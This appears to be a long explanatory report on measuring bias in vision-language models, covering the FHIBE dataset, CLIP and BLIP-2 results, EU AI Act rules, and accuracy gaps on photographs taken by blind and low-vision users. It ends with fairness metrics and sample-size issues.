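FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries or areas. Every participant agreed to the use of their photographs and can withdraw them at any time and keep the payment. Sony promises to replace withdrawn images with similar ones where it can. The right to withdraw protects participants, but it also means two audits a year apart may use slightly different images.

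Most FHIBE participants sent several photographs of themselves, including old ones, and 417 people appeared in someone else's photographs. Participants used 785 camera models. Nearly 45% of the images come from Africa and about 41% from Asia and Oceania. Only 4.4% come from Europe, but Xiang and colleagues believe FHIBE is the first public dataset of its kind to include consenting people from the European Union.

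The dataset has labels for 71 attributes. Participants reported their age, pronouns, ancestry and Fitzpatrick skin type, along with details such as hairstyle, pose, and what they were doing with objects or other people. Professional annotators outlined bodies, clothing and facial features, and marked as many as 33 body landmarks, such as an ankle or the inner corner of an eye. Labels for the surroundings, lighting and camera let a tester check whether any of these explains a gap between groups.

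Participants could also disclose a disability, but Sony publishes only the totals, to protect their privacy. A tester therefore can't use FHIBE to learn whether a model describes disabled people less accurately than others.

Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry subregion and skin type divides the people in FHIBE into 1,234 intersectional groups. The groups range from one image to 1,129, with a median of nine. Each main participant supplied about six images on average, so a typical group may contain only one or two people. Dropping ancestry leaves 92 groups with a median of 42 images. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best-served and worst-served groups, they considered only those with at least ten people, which almost certainly excluded most of the 1,234.

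Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and used just over a third of them, so each image in the finished set cost nearly $30. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost around another $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per finished image. That doesn't include the pay of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at some point over two to three years. For comparison, GeoDE, a set of photographs of objects, cost $1.08 per image.

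The pay, though fair, gave impostors a reason to submit other people's pictures. Median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage, and contractors offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older adults. Paying by demographic group can therefore make self-reported labels less reliable. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, which more often showed older and lighter-skinned people. It then searched online for pictures of 400 randomly chosen people from those who remained, found 14, and removed them too. If that sample was typical, a few dozen doubtful cases probably remain.

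### What CLIP and BLIP-2 did with the photographs

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test two old vision-language models, CLIP (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023). BLIP-2 is a generative model from Salesforce.

For CLIP, the researchers wrote 16 short texts about gender, with several wordings for each label, and took the text closest to each photograph as the model's answer. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of the images of people who use "he/him" and 38% of the images of people who use "she/her". Xiang and colleagues interpret this as treating men as the default kind of person. Neutral labels aren't mistakes, and an app that used them for everyone would avoid misgendering. The problem is that CLIP uses them unevenly, which could lead an app to describe a man as "a person on a bench" but a woman as "a woman on a bench".

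Hair strongly influenced CLIP's answers. The model frequently misgendered people whose hair didn't fit the stereotype for their gender, such as long-haired people who use "he/him".

CLIP also associated people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes, and people of African or Asian ancestry with rural ones. The rural result could partly reflect where participants took their photographs. The researchers tested the outdoor association more directly by covering the person with a black mask and having CLIP classify the scene as indoors or outdoors again. Accuracy rose for indoor scenes and fell for outdoor ones. The visible person had apparently made CLIP more likely to choose "outdoors", and the effect was particularly strong for people of African ancestry. Such a model could describe a room incorrectly to a blind user because of the ancestry of the person in it.

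The researchers asked BLIP-2 questions that didn't mention gender or ancestry. When asked why someone was likeable, it often cited gender, with answers such as "because she is a woman". It chose the wrong pronouns five times as often for people who use "she/her" as for people who use "he/him". When asked for a person's occupation, it sometimes gave harmless answers such as "teacher" and sometimes answered "prostitute", "drug dealer" or "thief". These answers varied with the person's gender and ancestry.

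In another prompt, the researchers asked what crime the person had committed. A photograph can't show this, so the right response is to reject the question. They counted an answer as toxic if it contained a word from a prepared list. Toxic answers were more common for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he/him".

The researchers chose the wordings that BLIP-2 answered most often, so the test shows the model's answers when it did respond. Current models have been trained far more to refuse such questions, and their rates could be very different. The CLIP results may be more relevant today, because many generative models still use a contrastive model's image encoder, though not necessarily the one tested here.

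### When two test sets disagree

Meta released FACET, another dataset for testing bias, in 2023. It contains about 32,000 licensed images of some 50,000 people, with labels for the kind of work or activity each person appears to be doing. Annotators judged each person's age group, gender and skin tone from the image, using the Monk scale for skin tone. FairFace, an older and widely used dataset by Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo, contains 108,501 faces.

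| | FHIBE | FACET | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | People, usually full-length | People in varied scenes | Cropped faces |
| Gender label | Self-reported pronouns | Perceived gender | Perceived gender, male or female |
| Race or ancestry label | Self-reported ancestry | None | Perceived race, seven categories |
| Skin-tone label | Self-reported, Fitzpatrick | Perceived, Monk | None |
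| Consent from the people shown | Yes | No | No |

FairFace is designed to include similar numbers of faces in each racial category, which makes it convenient for comparing how a model labels faces across those categories. Its images are cropped tightly around the face, so they can't be used to test whether a model misjudges a room because of the person in it. FACET's images include the surroundings, but its labels don't distinguish between groups with similar skin tones and different ancestry.

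The choice of dataset can change which group a model appears to work better for. Xiang and colleagues tested person detectors, models that find people in a picture, on FHIBE and FACET. The detectors did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE and on lighter-skinned people in FACET.

They looked for an explanation in FHIBE's other labels, using regression and decision trees, statistical methods that identify which features predict a model's errors. Body pose, contact such as hugging, the shape of the image and the number of visible body landmarks were all related to performance. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, performed better when more landmarks were visible. Among images with many visible landmarks, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant.

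Visibility alone could produce opposite results in the two datasets. Suppose a detector finds 98% of people whose whole body is visible and 80% of people who are partly hidden, whatever their skin tone. Suppose also that the datasets differ only in who tends to be partly hidden.

| Dataset | Group | Fully visible | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Darker-skinned | 90% | 96.2% |
| First | Lighter-skinned | 60% | 90.8% |
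| Second | Darker-skinned | 60% | 90.8% |
| Second | Lighter-skinned | 90% | 96.2% |

The first figure is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 80, and the others are calculated the same way. Both datasets show a gap of 5.4 points, but in opposite directions, even though the detector performs equally well across groups when people are equally visible. Visibility is a confounder, a factor that differs between the groups and affects the score.

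The comparison among clearly visible people used only FHIBE, so it does more to explain FHIBE's result than FACET's. The two datasets also differ in who assigned the skin-tone labels and which scale they used, which could explain some of the disagreement. A difference can also lose statistical significance simply because fewer images remain.

Testing only clear images can also hide disparities, as Barocas and colleagues illustrate with lighting. Dim light harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test that uses only well-lit photographs will miss that gap. Similarly, a tool that shows no bias when people are fully visible may still be unfair to people who are partly out of the frame. Xiang and colleagues conclude that most of the disparity came from images with hidden body parts. Photographs by blind people often cut off part of the subject, so such images matter most for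 an assistive tool. Testers should therefore include them, record how much of each person is visible, and report the gap separately for clear and cut-off photographs.

FHIBE's other labels helped to explain several more gaps in the specialised models:

- Face detectors did better for people who use "she/her". For a detector called RetinaFace, much of the difference came from baldness, which made faces harder to find.
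- Face-verification models, which judge whether two photographs show the same person, did worse for people who use "she/her", whose hairstyles varied more from one picture to the next.
- Models that outline facial features did worse for older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly.

These findings suggest different fixes. A developer who knew only that verification was worse for women might collect more photographs of women, when it would be more direct to make the model handle changes of hairstyle. Whatever the mechanism, results still differ between women and men, or between old and young, and an older user with a white beard still gets a worse result.

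The specialised models most often did best for people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They most often did worst for people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. Some models departed from this pattern, so an audit of one model is weak evidence about how another will perform. The face detector RetinaFace did worst for men of African ancestry with skin type II, while MTCNN, another face detector, did best for women of African ancestry with the same skin type.

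### What posed photographs leave out

People in FHIBE tend to stand close to the camera, in the middle of the frame, because of the instructions for taking the photos. Every image had to show the head, at least 70% of each contractor's images had to show the whole body, and no image could include more than two participants. The instructions also ruled out digital zoom, filters and blur, except blur from the person's own movement. The team painted over any other people in the background.

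These photographs are easier than most, and many models scored higher on FHIBE than on test images from the web. FHIBE is less varied than FACET, with a Vendi score (a standard measure of visual variety) of 69.6 compared with 93.5. But it is much more varied than Casual Conversations v2, a consent-based set of videos in which people mostly face the camera indoors, which scored 41.9.

A good result on FHIBE therefore doesn't show that an app will describe a stranger equally well when a blind user photographs them off-centre, half in shadow and from a low angle. Gaps may be larger in such pictures, or may affect different groups. FHIBE also includes only adults who could pass a short English test.

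A model may have seen web photographs during training, in which case a test that uses them partly measures memory. FHIBE largely avoids this problem. Sony removed images that its checks found online, mainly to guard against stolen pictures, and this also makes it less likely that the models had trained on the remaining images.

### What EU law requires and allows

The European Union's AI Act affects whether developers must look for bias and which labels they may use. These rules changed in July 2026, so many older summaries are out of date.

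*Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, and their data must sufficiently represent the people they intend the system to be used on. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary app that describes photographs is probably not high-risk, but a tool sold as a medical device might be.

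As of December 2026, even providers of high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

Article 4a of the EU AI Act, which is already in force, widens an earlier permission to use sensitive data for this work. It lets developers of any AI system, and organisations that use one, process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. Sensitive data include racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender as such. For systems that are not high-risk, the article permits these checks but does not require them.

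To meet the conditions, the developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must secure the sensitive data, limit who can see them, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed them. The ban on sharing makes the provision a poor legal basis for publishing a test set or giving labelled photographs to an outside auditor. FHIBE relies on its participants' consent instead.

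Article 5 separately prohibits AI systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as measurements of the face, to infer their race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The July changes left this ban in place. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which draws on the European Commission's guidelines, a system that claimed to infer someone's race from their voice would break the rule, but one that sorted people by skin colour would not. The list of prohibited inferences does not include gender, age or disability.

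The ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives preventing ethnic bias in recruitment software as an example. A tester can therefore generally use a classifier to add race labels to test photographs, provided the photographs were collected lawfully and the use of the data complies with data protection law. Under the guidelines, a separate ban on mass scraping of faces for recognition also doesn't cover face databases for training or testing AI, as long as nobody uses them to identify people. Data protection law still applies to these databases, so a scraped collection may still be unlawful.

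The labelling exception would be less likely to apply to an app that told its user a passer-by's race based on their face, because the app would be classifying a person in daily life rather than preparing a dataset. Whether the ban covers the app may depend on how it works and on whether the feature is a minor, technically necessary part of another service. Describing skin colour is legally safer and closer to what a camera can record.

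## Measuring accuracy on photographs from the people who use the tools

Tests on web photographs usually overstate how well a description app will work for blind people. People who post pictures online can normally see them first and discard the bad ones. A blind photographer may cut off half the object, tilt the phone or leave the light off without knowing. Blind people also photograph things that the usual test sets leave out, such as white canes and Braille displays. FHIBE doesn't solve this problem, because it consists of posed pictures of people.

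### The 15-point gap

In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2024) measured the difference by testing 25 versions of CLIP. The versions ranged from small to large, and their training sets from 1.4 million to 3.8 billion image-text pairs. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, so the results describe older models, but the method would work just as well on newer ones.

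The researchers used two collections from blind and low-vision people. ORBIT contains 3,822 videos of 486 objects, which 67 people filmed on their phones. They filmed each object alone (the "clean" videos) and among other things (the "clutter" videos). VizWiz-Classification contains 8,900 photographs from the larger VizWiz collection. More than 11,000 people contributed to that larger collection by asking an app questions about their pictures. For comparison, the researchers used MS-COCO and Open Images, two standard test sets of pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

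MS-COCO has 80 object labels and Open Images has about 20,600. Picking the right label out of 20,600 is much harder than picking it out of 80, so the researchers set the same task for every dataset:

1. Draw N labels at random from the dataset.
2. Draw M photographs for each label.
3. Have the model match each photograph to whichever of the N labels has the most similar embedding.
4. Repeat this with T different sets of labels, and average over all T × N × M answers.

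With 20 labels, for example, a model that guesses at random will be right 5% of the time on any dataset.

The models averaged 51.5% on the photographs from blind people and 66.5% on the web photographs, a gap of 15 percentage points. Across the models, the gap ranged from 6.7 points for the largest design trained on LAION-2B to 22.8 points for a small design trained on only 14 million pairs.

Two tasks with the same number of labels can still differ in difficulty. ORBIT's labels are the names that participants gave their own belongings. According to the paper's supplement, they include "my braille displat" and "clickr", as well as "airpods", "my airpods" and "apple airpods" as separate labels. If a random draw put two of the AirPods labels in the same task, a sensible answer could count as an error. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from the labels rather than the photographs.

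### Separating the object from the quality of the picture

Blind people's photographs differ from web photographs in several ways at once. Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression to separate the effects of these differences. The method estimates how much each feature of a photograph changes the chance of a correct answer when the other recorded features stay the same. Without it, if photographs of canes happened to be blurrier than photographs of mugs, a simple comparison of blurry and sharp photographs could attribute to blur some errors that occurred because the model is worse at recognizing canes.

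The equation is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α₁ + β₁X + α₂D + β₂DX

Here p is the probability that the model names the object correctly. X lists the picture's quality problems, with 1 for each one present and 0 for each one absent, and β₁ gives the effect of each problem. D is 1 if the object is something only blind people use, such as a guide cane, and 0 otherwise. β₂ shows whether a quality problem has a larger or smaller effect in pictures of those objects.

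The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so the coefficients are hard to read directly. A coefficient of −1 divides the odds by about 2.7, which lowers a 60% chance of a correct answer to 36% but a 90% chance only to 77%. The researchers therefore averaged each effect over all the photographs and reported it in percentage points.

| Problem | Effect in ORBIT (clean) | Effect in VizWiz |
|---|---|---|
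| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Tilted or unusual viewpoint | −9 | −8 |
| Object partly hidden | −9 | −14 |
| Poor lighting | −23 | −8 |

Bad framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz but seemed to raise it in ORBIT, because the regression left out a confounder, the phone's distance from the object. ORBIT's participants started each video with the phone close to the object and then moved away, so the early frames often cut off part of the object but also showed it large.

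With picture quality held constant, accuracy was 29 points lower for objects that only blind people use. Most quality problems reduced accuracy no more for these objects than for ordinary ones, but poor lighting was an exception. In the supplement's results for individual models, it caused a larger loss for these objects in 21 of the 25 versions, and the extra loss averaged 16 points across all 25. That average comes from only 205 badly lit frames. The regression also treats every frame as independent, although many come from the same video, so all these effects are less certain than they look.

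The regression included no web photographs, so it does not show how much each problem contributed to the 15-point gap. Multiplying each problem's frequency by its effect on accuracy gives a rough estimate. Blur affected about 33% of ORBIT's frames of ordinary objects and lowered accuracy on those frames by 11 points, which reduces average accuracy by 0.33 × 11 = 3.6 points. Adding viewpoint, hidden objects and lighting brings the total to about 7 points. The same calculation for VizWiz gives about 3 points. Objects that only blind people use made up 8% of the ORBIT frames and reduce ORBIT's average accuracy by another 2 points.

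These calculations leave much of the gap unexplained, even if we generously assume that web photographs have no quality problems. The rest could come from ORBIT's labels, differences in the ordinary objects each dataset contains, or flaws that the annotators didn't record. An app that warned users about blur and bad light would help, but on this evidence it would not eliminate the gap.

### Canes, Braille displays and other disability objects

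Massiceti and colleagues sorted ORBIT's objects into 431 ordinary ones and 55 "disability objects", which help blind and low-vision people, and classed 42 of the 55 as used only by blind people. The sorting was imprecise in places. The 42 include hearing aids, magnifiers and dog poo, and a few white canes were grouped with the ordinary objects, one of them under the misspelled label "white came". These misplaced canes would probably make the measured gap between the two groups slightly too small.

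For each of the 55 disability objects, the researchers set up two tasks, each with 20 labels. The correct label was the disability object in one task and an ordinary object in the other, and the 19 wrong labels were always ordinary objects. They ran each pair of tasks five times, with 100 frames per task each time, so every model labelled 27,500 frames of disability objects and 27,500 of ordinary objects.

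| Object | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.9% | 50.9% |
| Disability | 41.8% | 25.8% |
| Used only by blind people | 36.5% | 22.6% |

In the clean videos, disability objects were 17.1 points behind ordinary ones, and objects that only blind people use were 22.4 points behind. The published paper's text gives these gaps as 21.1 and 25.3 points, which doesn't match its table of results. The table is more likely to be right, because the supplement's figures for the first gap, broken down by training data size, also average 17.1 points.

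In cluttered photographs, the gaps grew to 25.1 and 28.3 points. Models trained on more data recognised both kinds of object better, but the gap between the two stayed roughly the same. Larger models did not reduce it either.

A likely reason is that these objects rarely appear in the training captions. The researchers searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B for 222 terms for disability objects and 312 terms for ordinary ones. Per search term, ordinary objects came up about 16 to 17 times as often as disability objects in each dataset, and adding more data of the same kind would not change that ratio.

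This ratio understates how rare most disability objects are, because glasses account for 17,620 of the 18,326 matches for disability objects that the supplement lists in LAION-400M. The search terms for glasses included "glass" and "frame", which also appear in captions about drinking glasses and picture frames. Without the 15 terms for glasses, ordinary objects had about 400 times as many matches per term as disability objects. Guide canes had 21 matches, Braille readers had four and digital book players had none.

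These numbers are more useful as comparisons than as totals. The word "man" occurs about 3.5 million times in the same captions, yet "car" and "vehicle" together have fewer than 23,000 matches. The researchers may have counted each distinct phrase, such as "red car", only once.

They found a similar pattern when objects were described in different ways. Blind people often describe an object by how it feels, so the researchers labelled 208 ORBIT objects both by colour ("yellow mug") and by material ("plastic cup"). CLIP was 7.1 points less accurate with the material labels, and materials came up about a quarter as often as colours in the captions. The captions may not fully explain the gap, since a photograph usually shows colour more clearly than material. Sighted people might also do worse with "plastic" than with "yellow".

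OWL-ViT, a detector built on CLIP, inherited CLIP's difficulty recognising disability objects. It draws a box around whatever object the user names, which could help someone find a dropped cane. It found six of ten ordinary objects in every test frame, but only three of ten disability objects. The researchers deliberately picked the objects that CLIP recognised best and worst, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

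### What five example photographs can fix

Massiceti and colleagues also tried a remedy called few-shot learning, which gives the model a few example pictures of each object. They averaged the embeddings of five photographs to get a prototype for the object, then gave each new photograph the label of the nearest prototype. This bypasses the captions because the comparison doesn't use the object's name.

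They compared it with two methods that keep the labels but have GPT-4 write a description of each object. The table includes the better of the two.

| Method | Disability, clean | Ordinary, clean | Disability, clutter | Ordinary, clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 25.8% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4 descriptions | 50.1% | 57.0% | 34.2% | 49.4% |
| Five photographs | 86.2% | 88.3% | 54.5% | 69.1% |

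In the clean videos, five photographs per object cut the gap from 17.1 points to 2.1 and more than doubled accuracy for disability objects. In clutter, a gap of 14.6 points remained. Forty photographs per object were hardly better than five. For models trained on fewer than 100 million pairs, the gap in clutter fell only from 20.3 points to 18.5. An embedding summarises the whole picture, so other objects in a cluttered photograph probably move its embedding away from the right prototype.

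The clutter results also show why the gap alone is not enough to judge a repair. GPT-4's descriptions left a gap of 15.2 points, almost the same as the example photographs. But the model recognised about a third of the disability objects with the descriptions, compared with more than half with the photographs. The descriptions narrowed the gap partly by making the model slightly worse at recognising ordinary objects.

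An app could use this method by having people film their own belongings once. That would suit a cane or a talking book player, which the owner uses every day. It would not help with an unfamiliar object in a shop, and blind users would have to do extra work for something sighted users get automatically.

### Household income and country

Blind people also differ from one another, but Massiceti and colleagues treated the users in ORBIT and VizWiz as a single group, so we can learn little about those differences from the two datasets. The clearest evidence on income comes from Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of everyday things in homes in 63 countries. The households' monthly incomes range from $27 to $19,671, adjusted for local prices. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) divided the photographs into four income groups of about equal size and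 tested CLIP on them.

The researchers used CLIP to search the collection. For a topic such as "toilet paper", CLIP scored every photograph by its similarity to those words. If N photographs in the collection showed toilet paper, the researchers took the N photographs with the highest scores and counted how many of them showed it. Recall is that count divided by N.

CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest of the four income groups. For toilet paper, recall rose from 7.3% in the poorest group to 36.7%, 69.9% and 86.5% in the successively richer groups. Of the 199 topics with photographs from all four groups, 137 followed a similar trend. Seven of the ten countries with the lowest recall were in Africa and had low average incomes. The ten with the highest recall were in the Americas, Europe and Asia, and all but a few, such as Guatemala, had high incomes. Income and country overlap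 too much for the country figures to isolate a separate effect of location.

Some of these misses occur because Dollar Street labels objects by their use. Its pictures of "toilet paper" include grass, leaves and newspaper, and an app that called the newspaper a newspaper would be giving a blind user the right answer. But recall for toilets and wardrobes was also below 15% in the poorest group and above 80% in the richest, and improvised substitutes seem less likely to explain the whole gap for those objects.

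Searching a collection is also a different task from naming one photograph. Suppose CLIP's similarity to "toilet" is 0.29 for a photograph of a rich family's toilet, 0.26 for the same family's sink and 0.25 for a poor family's toilet. A search for "toilet" that returns two photographs would include the rich family's sink and miss the poor family's toilet. But an app describing the poor family's photograph compares labels for that one picture, so it would still answer "toilet" if every other label scored lower. The recall figures are therefore a good guide to searching a photo library, but they probably exaggerate the gap in describing what is in front of the camera.

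Filtering training data by CLIP score will tend to remove more photographs of poor homes than of rich ones, because photographs of poor homes get lower similarity scores. The average score was 0.233 for the poorest group and 0.256 for the richest. Nwatu and colleagues found that the poorest group also scored lowest with two larger versions of CLIP.

None of these studies tested models on photographs taken by blind people from poor households. Both problems may well affect these photographs, but the size of the combined gap is unknown.

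### Culture in VizWiz photographs

Karamolegkou, Rust and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models under Cultural and Inclusive Considerations*, looked for cultural differences within VizWiz. They hired 165 people to search the collection for pictures connected with their culture, and kept the ones that at least two people agreed on. This produced 324 images from 60 cultures, with new captions that included the cultural details.

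Sixty people then judged captions for 100 of the images without knowing that models had written some of them. They rated captions by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the six models, accurate more than 90% of the time. They judged that more than half of the captions by the older BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP were inaccurate. Even the best models confused Bahraini, Jordanian and Egyptian banknotes, a serious mistake for a blind person paying in cash.

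The study compares models using 324 images from 60 cultures. That is about five images per culture, far too few to show that a model is less accurate for Jordanians than for Norwegians. The banknote errors suggest possible differences between cultures that a larger test could examine.

The models' ranking on the study's automatic scores changed with who wrote the reference captions. The study used CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. Against VizWiz's original captions, the open model Idefics2 scored 80.2 and GPT-4o scored 66.8. Against the new cultural captions, GPT-4o scored 99.8 and Idefics2 scored 78.4. The photographs and the models' captions were the same both times. If the reference captions leave out the name of a festival or a coin, a model gets no credit for including it and may lose points.

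*Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on the same 324 cultural images and on 500 ordinary VizWiz images. Five models scored about the same on both sets, but three scored 20 to 26 points lower on the cultural one. The scoring method, RefCLIPScore, uses CLIP's embeddings and may have trouble with the same blurred pictures and unusual objects as CLIP, so its scores for captions meant for blind people are questionable. Karamolegkou and colleagues also read the captions and found that about a third of those by two of the best models were correct but generic, for example describing a coin without saying which country it came from.

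### Newer models as visual assistants

The 2025 evaluation began with a survey of 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment. 87% said they used AI for visual help or would use it, 9% said they would not, and 4% were unsure. The 87% includes people who were willing to use AI but hadn't yet done so, so it doesn't measure current use. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they reached people who were already comfortable online.

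The most useful answers were complaints, often about errors that participants couldn't check. Participants also mentioned problems with handwriting, Braille, currency, bad lighting and cluttered scenes, much the same things that CLIP had handled poorly.

The researchers then tested seven generative models on 1,036 ORBIT clips. The models had to name the object in their own words, and another language model graded the answers.

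| Model | General objects | Assistive objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 65.1% | 44.2% | 20.9 |
| InternVL2.5-MPO | 59.1% | 36.5% | 22.6 |
| LLaVA-Video | 65.7% | 41.3% | 24.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52.2% | 25.3% | 26.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 56.0% | 26.0% | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 69.8% | 39.7% | 30.1 |
| VideoChat-Flash | 56.0% | 20.8% | 35.2 |

Every model did much worse on assistive objects, so the problem extends beyond CLIP and beyond tasks with fixed labels. The average gap of 27 points is larger than CLIP's, but that doesn't show that the problem had grown, because naming an object freely is harder than picking from 20 labels, particularly when the name is as specialized as "liquid level indicator". Qwen2-VL had the highest score on general objects but also one of the largest gaps, so a developer who chose a model by its overall score could miss the problem.

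The models also did much worse in other languages than in English. On 500 VizWiz questions, the nine models scored between 40.2% and 75.6% in English. On translations of the same questions into 34 other languages, they scored between 16.9% and 44.9%. PaliGemma scored highest in English and lowest in the other languages. It had been trained on VizWiz questions, which probably inflated its English score, and it often replied in English to questions in other languages. It makes sense to count those replies as failures, because someone who doesn't speak English can't use them, but replying in the wrong language is a different problem from misreading the picture and needs a different fix.

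The most worrying result was on questions the video could not answer, such as a request to read a parcel when no writing was visible. The seven video models handled only 7.7% to 17.7% of these correctly and tended to invent answers to the rest. They scored 56.0% to 78.2% on questions about visible features such as colour. Prompting the models to express uncertainty helped only a little and made some models refuse questions they could have answered. Blind people will ask unanswerable questions more often than sighted people, because they can't see when what they are asking about is out of frame. A model that invents answers therefore serves them worse, even if it treats every photograph the same way.

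These models were all small enough to run cheaply and are now well behind the best commercial ones. Karamolegkou and colleagues did not test the systems inside Be My AI or Google's apps, so we can't tell from their results how often today's apps make the same mistakes.

### Tests from 2026

Newer work has moved from naming objects to harder tasks. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (Azim, Borg and colleagues, 2026) tests whether open models can locate the part of a VizWiz photograph that answers the user's question. This could reveal when a model gives the right dose for a medicine by guessing from the brand rather than finding the number on the label.

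Video is closer than photographs to what live camera features have to handle. EgoBlind, an earlier collection, has 1,392 videos by blind people and 5,311 questions about them, but the questions come after the recording. *VIABench* (2026) adds new videos from blind people and argues for testing help while events are happening.

Navigation tests have mostly used images that did not come from the people who use the tools. In *VLAN*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real scenes as editable 3D environments and asked seven open models to guide different users through them. Guidance for blind users had to give distances in steps and directions by the clock face, warn of risks, and tell the user to stop if the route was blocked. The models met all these requirements in 11.8% to 43.6% of cases.

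Safe directions would also fail if they were given in metres, so a low score does not always mean dangerous advice. Instructions that sound right but omit something a blind person needs are a worse problem, and Molmo2-8B often gave them. Its instructions were the closest to the reference answers in overall similarity, at 0.781 out of 1, but only 13.1% of them met every requirement.

The same models succeeded in 27.5% to 55.8% of cases when guiding a humanoid robot and in 0.4% to 34.7% when guiding a wheelchair user. Each kind of user had different requirements, so the difference reflects how strict each test was as well as how well the models serve each group. Hu and colleagues also tested 30 real-world routes, where most models did worse.

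Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness and Low Vision*, used staged photographs of chairs and asked each question 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted four or six evenly spaced chairs correctly every time, but miscounted some uneven arrangements of three or five chairs every time, so a user who asked again would have heard the same wrong number. Although the study was published in 2026, its models date from 2024 or earlier, and the counting test used only eight scenes. The results are still a good reason to vary the scene as well as repeat the question.

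Nobody appears to have remeasured the original 15-point gap with current models. Later tests either lack a comparison set of web photographs or don't use photographs taken by blind people. The gap may well have shrunk, since it was already down to 6.7 points in the largest version of CLIP, but in larger models the gap for disability objects did not shrink in the same way.

A repeat of the study would need new photographs, because VizWiz has been public for years and some models have trained on it. The new study could also have blind and sighted people photograph the same objects in the same rooms, so that any difference in accuracy would come from how they take the pictures. Comparing accuracy on canes and mugs would separately measure the effect of the object photographed.

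## Turning scores into a gap: metrics, sample size and uncertainty

Most of the tests described so far report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. A model that looks for umbrellas in photographs can miss one that is there or report one that isn't, and accuracy counts both mistakes together. The choice of measure, the number of photographs and the number of groups all affect the gap a tester reports.

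### Four measures of the same answers

Three other measures separate the two mistakes. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of photographs with an umbrella in which the model reports one. The false positive rate is the share of photographs without an umbrella in which the model reports one. Precision is the share of the model's umbrella reports that are correct.

Precision can show a gap even when a model works identically for two groups. Suppose a tester has 1,000 photographs of women, 500 of which show an umbrella, and 1,000 photographs of men, 100 of which show one. In both groups, the model finds 80% of the umbrellas and wrongly reports an umbrella in 5% of the other photographs. Its precision is 94% for women (400 of 425 reports are correct) but 64% for men (80 of 125), because fewer of the men's photographs show an umbrella.

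| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with an umbrella | 500 | 100 |
| Photographs without one | 500 | 900 |
| Correct umbrella reports | 400 | 80 |
| False umbrella reports | 25 | 45 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Precision | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 0.875 | 0.935 |

By precision, the model is 30 points worse for men. By accuracy, it is 6 points better for them, because it handles photographs without umbrellas best and most of the men's photographs have none. Both gaps come entirely from prevalence, the share of photographs that contain the object. If α is the prevalence, then:

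precision = α × TPR / (α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR)

Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, argue that testers should either compare true and false positive rates or give every group the same prevalence. They point out that prevalence in most image datasets simply reflects how the dataset was assembled.

Prevalence does matter to users, though. If few of the men a blind person photographs carry umbrellas, an app's umbrella reports about men will be wrong more often. Precision measures this correctly only if umbrellas appear about as often in the test photographs as in the user's own.

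All four measures require a yes-or-no answer, but models like CLIP produce a score, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold finds more umbrellas but also produces more false reports. For face recognition, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends using one threshold for every group, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). A single threshold makes sense for description apps too. Separate thresholds could even out one of the error rates across groups, but an app would then need to know which group each person belonged to.

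Average precision does not require a threshold. The tester ranks all the photographs by score, works down the list, records the precision so far at each photograph that contains an umbrella, and averages those figures. The result still depends on prevalence, so a model that ranked the photographs at random would score about 0.5 on the women's photographs above and 0.1 on the men's. Another threshold-free measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a photograph with an umbrella scores higher than one without, which is 0.5 for both groups if the ranking is random.

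### Difference, ratio, worst group and spread

Testers can also state the same gap in several ways. Suppose an update to an app reduces its errors for both of two groups.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, group A | 10% | 2% |
| Errors, group B | 20% | 6% |
| Difference | 10 points | 4 points |
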